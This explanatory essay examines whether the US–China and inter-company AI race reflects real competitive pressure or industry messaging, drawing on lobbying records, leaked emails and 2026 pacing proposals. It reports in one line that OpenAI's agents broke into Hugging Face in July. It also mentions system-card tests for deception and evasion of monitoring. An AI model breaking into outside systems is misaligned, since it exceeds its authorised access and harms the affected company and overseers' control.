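# Is the AI race driven by market pressure or by the companies' own messaging?

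## What does it mean to say the AI race is real or manufactured?

The "AI race" usually means the competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence, both among companies and between the United States and China. People use the phrase to describe this competition and, just as often, to argue for a policy. If a rival will win unless we hurry, then rules, long tests and pauses all seem likely to make us lose. The White House called its 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

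Critics reply that the companies have manufactured the race, or at least inflated it, because it brings them contracts and lighter rules. The race narrative is the claim, which may be false, that AI developers or countries are in a contest in which whoever slows down loses something decisive. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, capital, staff or position that a developer suffers, or expects to suffer, if it moves more slowly than its rivals. This loss could in principle be measured. The narrative can add to the pressure, because what a company expects to lose depends partly on what it has heard about the race.

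### How a model gets from training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and ByteDance. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and others can run and adapt them. Most top American models stay on computers the developer controls, and customers pay for access.

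Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes the stages of training. In pretraining, the model first learns from a huge amount of data: public web pages, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Engineers save snapshots during training and test several of them along with the finished model. They also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone got around its refusals.

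Staff test whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, break into computer systems or take over the company's own AI research. They also look for deception and attempts to evade monitoring. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, and outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran others. The company compares the results with danger thresholds written beforehand, chooses safeguards to match and decides whether to release the model. It treated Opus 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model could not replace the few experts capable of designing new ones, and it kept the protections it had used for the previous Opus model. Safeguards continue after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth",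 in which developers combine protections in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage.

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report these tests, the safeguards and the reasoning behind the release. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models together and follow their own schedule. In both, the company is assessing its own products, and it has some discretion over what to test. Anthropic may skip "uplift trials", experiments on how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when a model does not advance the frontier and the results are unlikely to change the assessment. Skipping them may be a sensible way to save effort or a shortcut taken under pressure, and an outsider will struggle to tell which from the card. These decisions come up often, as models are released in quick succession.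 Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with its own system card, in September 2026.

### Three contests under one word

In *AGI*, a talk on racing and cooperating, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) listed national strategies, research talent and business applications among the "many different competitions" that are called a race. Three contests matter for working out who is putting pressure on whom: between firms for customers, between firms for capital and staff, and between the United States and China.

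A developer that ships later than its rivals may lose customers to them, but not necessarily for good. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that AI products have few network effects, the advantages a product gains because many people use it, and that laboratories overtake one another on performance rankings month by month. On their account, a company in second place can take the lead within months. They allow that more durable advantages may yet appear.

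Companies' messaging can probably matter more in the competition for capital and staff than in the competition for customers, who can try the product. A developer has to pay for data centres and researchers long before the revenue arrives, and the investors and engineers it courts are betting on who will lead in a few years. A reputation for slowness could put them off even while its current customers are content.

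The United States and China are competing for military and economic standing, but people disagree about whether to call this a race. In the strict sense, a technology race is one in which the team that gets there first takes all or most of the benefits, as defined in *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *The Great AI Game*, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip) argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries. Arbel and Tokson disagree, because they see no finish line and argue that a leader's discoveries leak to competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

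The disagreement is mainly about whether AI will speed up its own improvement. If it does, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to let the follower catch up. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the importance of coming first also depends on the political situation. Coming second mattered enormously with the atomic bomb in the Second World War, but much less clearly in the Cold War, so it matters which of those the present rivalry resembles.

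Another dispute is whether China is racing at all. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, find no sign that it is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. They write that the race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI, but the article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent. A published plan is also better evidence about Beijing's priorities than about those of Chinese firms, and Brookings names the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba as exceptions who do talk about AGI.

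A law that slows every American AI developer would affect their race with each other differently from their race with China. Suppose the law made each of them test new models for an extra month. OpenAI and Google would keep roughly the same positions relative to each other, because both would wait. Only developers beyond the law's reach would gain. So even a company's well-founded fear of its domestic rivals does not show that the law would let China win, which would require evidence about Chinese developers.

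### Three explanations

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a higher chance of conflict. They wrote that the narrative partly reflected real changes, as research groups competed for a limited pool of talent and China announced national ambitions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says a race makes technical precautions less likely, whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

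Developers may talk and act as if they were racing because the competitive pressure exists whatever anyone says about it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes roughly this position, describing companies and nations that feel they must build and deploy AI rapidly to survive. Taking part may serve each one's short-term interest and still leave everyone worse off. If this is the whole explanation, the industry would behave much the same even if it never used the word "race".

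Alternatively, firms may exaggerate the pressure because doing so benefits them. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the framing as a political tool that holds back domestic regulation and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

The third possibility is that the story creates the pressure it describes by changing what people expect. Arbel and Tokson borrow the word "hyperstition" for a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Between states, this happens through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country speeds up to protect itself, its rival sees this as aggression and speeds up too, and each then has new evidence that the contest is real. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington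 think tank, made an early form of the argument, warning that the arms-race narrative itself "introduces significant new risks". Firms could fall into the same loop over launch dates and funding rounds.

All three explanations can hold at once. In a hypothetical case, a developer is considering holding a model back for three months of extra testing. If nobody ever spoke of a race, the delay would lose it 2% of its customers, but it tells legislators that it would lose 15%. A rival hears this kind of talk, believes that everyone is about to speed up, and brings its own launch forward, so the developer would now lose 6%. Of the 15 points in the public claim, two reflect pressure that existed from the start, four were created by talk of a race, and nine are still exaggeration. Someone who found only one of these parts could easily mistake it for the whole, so it is more useful to argue about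 how large each part is.

How much of the race is real and how much is manufactured may differ between contests and change over time. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think that a race to AGI was under way, though the rhetoric had moved in that direction and some people seemed to believe it had begun. A year later, writing with Matthew Rendall, they found that the race narrative had taken hold in the United States, but that China still did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

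### Why "who benefits?" does not settle it

The companies gain from the claim that there is a race, but that doesn't make the claim false. Anthropic, for instance, argues in an essay about 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. A government that took this advice would hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the advice might still be sound.

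A company's interest in claiming there is a race makes its claim weaker evidence. How far a claim should move a listener depends on the probability that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that the speaker would make it if it were false. Suppose a company would warn of a race with probability 0.9 if the race were real and, because the warning benefits it, with probability 0.8 if it were not. The ratio is about 1.1, so a listener who began at 50% should end at only about 53%. The warning is not evidence against a race either, since that would require companies to be more likely to give it when it is false.

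Profit can also result from a belief as easily as it can motivate one, and a sincere belief can still be wrong. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the survival of the free world was at stake in AI. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that, Transformer reports, now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Launching the fund is consistent both with believing the essay and with having written it to attract investors. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* suggests that companies selling services around geopolitical conflict, and their investors, are mainly after profit, but it finds deep conviction in the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic.

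### Four tests

What people say and do against their own interests is better evidence than a list of who benefits. The three explanations lead to different predictions on four points.

| Test | The pressure exists anyway | Firms exaggerate it | The story creates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do private statements match public ones? | Yes, with the same fear in internal messages | No, private estimates are calmer | Yes, and the fear grows after others talk of a race |
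| Do laggards lose customers? | Yes, once a better rival product appears | Few, or only briefly | Few at first, more once buyers expect the laggard to stay behind |
| Do firms speed up when a rival moves? | Yes, in response to products that take sales | No, the talk changes and the schedule does not | Yes, even in response to announcements and rumours |
| Do customers, investors or staff punish a slowdown? | Yes, with or without race talk | Hardly | Yes, but less if people stop reading slowness as defeat |

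All of these tests have flaws. Private messages tend to reach the public through lawsuits and leaks, so someone has usually selected them to serve a purpose. A company that falls behind may lose customers because its model is worse for reasons unrelated to caution, so a company that held back a competitive model provides better evidence. Two launches in the same week may share a cause, such as a delivery of new chips, and showing that one company reacted to the other requires evidence that it changed its launch date. Companies also choose when to slow down, and if they choose times when a pause does them little harm, the recorded pauses will understate the harm a pause usually does.

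It is hardest to distinguish pressure that would exist anyway from pressure created by talk of a race, because once the talk and the pressure reinforce each other, both kinds lead to frightened executives and early launches. Timing is the best clue. The pressure did not depend on the talk if developers lost customers or funding before they began to talk of a race, but it probably did if the talk and the rushed schedules came before any losses.

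## How have US companies used the idea of a race with China?

Journalists and foreign policy writers were describing AI as a race before Silicon Valley began citing China in its arguments against regulation. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published from 2012 to 2019. It looked for language that presented AI as a contest, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". The number of articles with this language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national AI plan. Most of the writers used such language only to describe the situation. The Americans who used it to call for change came mainly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department.

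In a larger count, CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared the competition story with three others, about killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared roughly as often as the other three together. But more than 95% of articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial news. Both studies stop before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the smaller one counts contests between companies as well as countries, so they are a poor guide to how common the China story is today. They do make it hard to argue that AI companies invented the language of a race, though the companies added a list of requests to it.

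### From China's 2017 plan to California's safety bill

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence circles noticed immediately. Transformer has traced the lobbying that followed. It cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ranked the new contest as equal to the space race or above it.

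In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg asked senators not to restrict American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, warning that the country would otherwise fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His change of tone probably had more to do with Facebook's interests than with China's abilities.

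Defence contractors also cited China when asking for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. Scale AI won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, which supplies AI software to armed forces, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures don't show how much of the rise came from lobbying, since the department had its own reasons to watch Chinese military technology.

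The National Security Commission on AI gave the argument about a race with China official standing in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and many of the other members also came from industry. Citing China's plans and progress, the commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. AI companies stood to gain from most of these recommendations, although the report came from a public body and so was not company lobbying in the ordinary sense.

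By 2024 investors were citing competition with China to oppose a safety bill. California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". That would be true only if the tests delayed American developers or raised their expenses enough for Chinese developers to overtake them, and the slogan includes no estimate of the delay or the expense. AI Now Institute researchers have found the same argument in disputes over antitrust and data privacy, where the proposed rules have even less to do with how fast companies can train models.

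### The reported "AGI Manhattan Project"

According to a New Yorker investigation, Sam Altman privately told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb. He said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. When the officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things" (Landymore, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*). He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*).

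One official who looked into the claim told the New Yorker that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala and Landymore both go beyond what this quotation supports. Kanchwala writes that intelligence officials in general found no evidence of such a project. Landymore writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, but Altman could have believed the claim and still used it as a sales pitch. Both accounts, and Transformer's, rely on the New Yorker, so they do not corroborate one another.

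PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* includes a denial from OpenAI, but reports it as a response to a different allegation from the same New Yorker investigation. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly suggested in 2017 that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described this "countries plan" as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because not funding it would become dangerous. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI called The New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said that staff had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and that executives dropped the plan after employees talked of quitting.

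Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had reportedly said earlier, without proof, that China was already running such a program.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight reasoning model, on the day of President Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. Two months later, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. In the covering letter, Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models but showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. He then made requests under five headings.

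| What OpenAI asked for | How China served as the reason | What else OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws, including safety rules like SB 1047, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones | Fewer legal duties and less liability |
| Strict export controls on China, and easier exports to countries that commit to "democratic AI" | China will otherwise spread its own AI abroad, as it did with Huawei equipment | A larger foreign market |
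| Freedom to train models on copyrighted material | Chinese developers will use the material whatever the law says | Cheaper data and less risk from lawsuits |
| Tax credits, government guarantees and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Global investment will otherwise flow to projects that China backs | Cheaper capital and electricity |
| Faster government purchasing and paid national security projects | China has ambitious targets for using AI in its own administration | A very large customer |

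Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document and reports that OpenAI invoked the country in every policy proposal. This is true of the five headings, but some of the smaller requests rest on other grounds. For example, Lehane complained that government security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three in the private sector, a complaint that does not depend on competition with China.

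Only the export controls would directly affect Chinese developers. The other proposals would cut American companies' costs or increase their sales, which would help against China only to the extent that those costs are holding American AI back. On copyright, Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could use all the data and American companies lost the protection of fair use (the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent), "the race for AI is effectively over". Such an imbalance could well matter, but American companies can also buy licences, so a loss in court might raise their costs rather than cut off their data. Lehane gave no estimate of how much worse their models would be. He also counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, but that number includes bills with no prospect of becoming law.

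OpenAI had stronger figures when it wrote to the government again in October 2025. It argued that the United States should build power supply faster, because China had added 429 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 (OpenAI, 2025). The gap is large and real, but it covers electricity for all uses, and the figures don't show how much of China's new capacity will power data centres.

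Companies and their executives also used the argument in elections. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta launched two super PACs, one for AI policy in California and the other for candidates for state office. It also funds the American Edge Project, whose chief executive has argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. In August 2026, eight years after his Senate testimony, Zuckerberg was still calling for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

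### The same race, opposite policies

Anthropic and Nvidia both say America must win, but they disagree about whether it should sell AI chips to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. In a 2024 essay, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then have the economic benefits if they became democracies. Otherwise, they would face an alliance whose armed forces were equipped with AI and stronger than their own.

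Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted tighter controls. Each side's position suits its business. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and doesn't sell chips. Nvidia had to write off billions of dollars of inventory after the government began to require licences for the H20, a chip the company made for China, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

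People disagree about what winning the race would mean. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, selling a rival the scarce chips it needs to get there is reckless. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, instead defined winning as having the world run on American technology. He would rather have Chinese developers depend on American chips than build their own. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and if AGI is not the finish line, much of the case for withholding chips no longer holds. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee on sales. Babic and Wong (2026) report that many in the American establishment, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, accused him of selling out national security. Babic and Wong also fault Amodei for emphasising safety at home while encouraging the idea of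 an arms race abroad.

OpenAI's leaders have differed on export controls. In March 2025 Lehane wanted to keep the strict controls on chip exports to China and suggested extending them to more kinds of chip. That August, according to R&D World, Altman told reporters that his instinct was that export controls don't work, though he was still worried about China. R1 has also been used to support different policies. OpenAI cited it in arguing for looser copyright rules, while Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. Even someone who accepts that there is a race with China needs other evidence to decide on each of these policies.

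### What Chinese plans and budgets show

The AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI and is mainly about putting AI to use across industries. Transformer describes the initiative's most urgent aims as strengthening the economy and coping with demographic change. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but it only promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" and sets no particular course. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are inventions that spread through an economy over decades. Translation also adds to the confusion, because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and lacks the dramatic overtones of the English one.

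China's public plans are limited evidence of its intentions, because a government that wanted to surprise its rival would be unlikely to announce it. It matters more that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state programme to build AGI on the American model would need. A secret project is still possible, but one of that size would have to take chips from Chinese companies that are already short of them.

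Chinese companies' investment in AGI is also a fraction of what American companies spend, according to Transformer. Kyle Chan of Brookings says they compete instead on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer whose leaders do talk about AGI, has raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That comparison covers only one Chinese start-up and the best-known American developer, and it leaves out what large groups like Alibaba spend from their own profits.

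But low spending could mean a lack of interest or a lack of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, says it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on larger models, partly because they lack chips and capital. A supporter of export controls could read this as proof that the controls are working and that China would race if it could. Chinese scientists also give other reasons for taking a different path. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. If they are right, larger language models would not be enough even with unlimited chips.

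### The rivalry that companies did not invent

Chinese developers make products that compete with American ones, whatever Beijing intends. DeepSeek trained R1 on the H800, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export rules, but OpenAI conceded that R1 matched several American models. In February 2026, Altman told CNBC that Chinese companies were near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has since become another prominent Chinese open model.

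Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. This lag is a rough measure of China's distance from the United States, and people often use it that way because most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed. But some open models are American, and a model can match another on standard tests while being less useful at work. Still, with a lag this short, an American developer that paused for half a year could find free alternatives as good as the product it was selling when it stopped.

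OpenAI appears to have responded to this competition. When it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Altman said that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. This explanation makes OpenAI look good, but a company gives up more by releasing a model than by issuing a warning, so the release is somewhat better evidence that the pressure is real. Jin and colleagues also found that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, but the same models are almost absent from American patents. Jin and colleagues suspect that legal caution keeps companies from naming the models, so patents may understate how much American businesses rely on them.

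The American and Chinese governments also have security interests that don't depend on what technology companies tell them, because advanced computing matters to armies and spies. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT made AI a mass-market product. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American controls and Chinese retaliation feed each other, with Taiwan as a possible flashpoint.

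American restrictions seem to change what Chinese developers do. Jin and colleagues tracked "forks", the copies that programmers make of public software projects to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, against 0.012 for American projects. The rise was clearest when the United States tightened its controls on computing power. After the 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need fewer advanced chips. These are associations, and other events in the same weeks, such as the release of a popular model, could explain part of the increase. If they do reflect the controls, China's developers responded by sharing more of their work and using chips more efficiently, rather than by starting a crash programme for AGI.

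### "A dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it a "dangerous fiction" that the United States and China are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the winner could dominate the loser permanently. His criticism is limited to that claim, since commercial and military rivalry can exist without such a race. He thinks the fiction is dangerous because it misdescribes China and because Americans who act on it could make it come true.

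The obvious reply is that China's intentions can change faster than America can respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party would eventually "wake up" to AGI, and a country that had slowed down in the meantime would regret it. This argument allows that China may not be racing yet. It also makes the case for speed very hard to refute, since no Chinese plan, however modest, could rule out a later change of mind. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American sprint could help cause such a change, and they want the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race. The disagreement is mainly about how far China's decisions depend on America's.

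There is little direct evidence on whether American talk of a race affects Chinese policy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its Action Plan in 2025. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, and it concerns the debate in China rather than any government decision. Talk of a race has not ruled out cooperation, either. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI.

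The critics also have affiliations and funders. Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), the unpublished paper behind Transformer's article, include the article's author and Transformer's editor. Rendall and colleagues also cite this paper for the spread of the race narrative in the United States, so they don't independently confirm Transformer's account of that spread. Verity Harding directs a Cambridge project that published a series of essays against the arms-race framing. She used to be head of policy at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

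Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded work on both sides of the argument. It is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses in the article. It also funded CSET and the research organisation RAND, both of which helped shape the Biden administration's policy of holding China back, according to Transformer. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

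## Do company leaders believe in the race they describe?

Companies' letters to the White House show what they want officials to believe. Lawsuits have also made public some of technology executives' private messages to one another, dating back to before OpenAI existed. In those messages, the executives worried most about Google.

### "Someone other than Google"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-style pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI launched about six months later. The exchange is in Internal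 Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of messages from court records.

Altman was already reasoning like someone in a race, but he wasn't under competitive pressure, because he had no AI company and so no customers or investors to lose. He was afraid that the wrong company would win the race. Musk had the same fear about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. He wrote in 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, according to Tom's Hardware.

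By September 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to fear each other as well. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman in an email that they all worried Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". But Musk was demanding control of the company they were planning, and Sutskever and Brockman now thought he might create one too. They asked Altman whether AGI was his main motivation. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. The same people evidently both feared a rival and hoped for profit. The email doesn't mention China, although Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that same year that China had begun its own AGI project.

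Rivals' spending also affected what OpenAI told the public. Altman and Brockman initially planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said the commitment was real and offered to cover what others didn't give. According to OpenAI's account, which Fortune (2024) reported, the nonprofit went on to raise less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

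### "Very, very worried" at Microsoft

Microsoft's executives had a more ordinary commercial fear of falling behind Google. In June 2019 chief technology officer Kevin Scott wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates. The exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott had dismissed the AI laboratories' game-playing systems as stunts. He changed his mind when he looked at the computing infrastructure behind them, and the gap between Google and Microsoft left him "very, very worried".

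Scott gave details in his email that his readers could check. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model, even with Google's design to work from. Google had had the model for at least six months before that. Scott could see the results in Google's products, where one measure of how well its search answered questions had jumped by ten percentage points and Gmail's auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He put Microsoft "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day and said it explained why he wanted to go ahead. Microsoft invested in OpenAI that year.

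Scott's email is good evidence that some of the pressure existed before AI companies used it as an argument in public. He wrote it three and a half years before ChatGPT came out, and he was reacting to a rival's products and engineering rather than to anyone's talk of a race. He expected Microsoft to lose customers but did not report that it already had. In December 2025, Altman likewise sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo in response to a stronger Google product.

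### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission reached a jury in April 2026. He testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk said Page expected AI to bring utopia and did not take its dangers seriously. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the jury a different motive for the lawsuit, saying that his clients had succeeded without Musk and that Musk "did not like that" (Fortune, 2026).

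Musk's testimony fits the emails of 2015 and 2016, but he gave it more than ten years after the conversation, while running a competitor to OpenAI, so the documents are more useful. Altman set out a five-part plan for the laboratory in a June 2015 email, which The Verge (2026) lists as Exhibit No. 5. The laboratory's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Eight months later Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years, according to The Tech Emails Files' index of the released emails.

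That request shows why a private email may not be candid. If Altman wanted money from Musk, who was very rich and already afraid of Google, then Google was a good subject to raise. Scott was also arguing for spending to the people who could approve it. Both men may have believed everything they wrote, but they also had reason to persuade their readers.

The available emails are also a selective sample. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records that OpenAI published some of Musk's emails in blog posts in March and December 2024 to defend itself against him, and that his lawsuit brought out others. Each side wanted to show that the other had betrayed the original mission, so messages about principled fears and broken promises were more likely to come out than routine ones about budgets. Most of Scott's four-page email is still blacked out. Its exhibit number begins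 with "DX", which usually marks a document from the defence, so Google may have submitted it. Google stood to gain from showing that Microsoft had fallen behind because of its own slow investment. The emails establish that some leaders feared rivals in private, but they can't show how often those leaders said the opposite.

### The calls to slow down together

In 2026 many of the same people began asking for limits on their own industry. On July 28 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about AI systems that may soon automate AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means developing AI more slowly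 than possible so that safety work keeps up.

The number of signatures rose from 1,171 to 1,324 within days. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but the signatories were a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the day the letter came out, with 546 signatories at Anthropic (9.8% of employees), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%). The percentages rely on rough staff totals from LinkedIn. Hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. The letter also wasn't purely a protest from below. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

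Amodei went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once.
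2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are keeping to it.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the first step. He added on the 13th that companies needn't wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work, and he mentioned his own proposal for an industry standards body. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports these replies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

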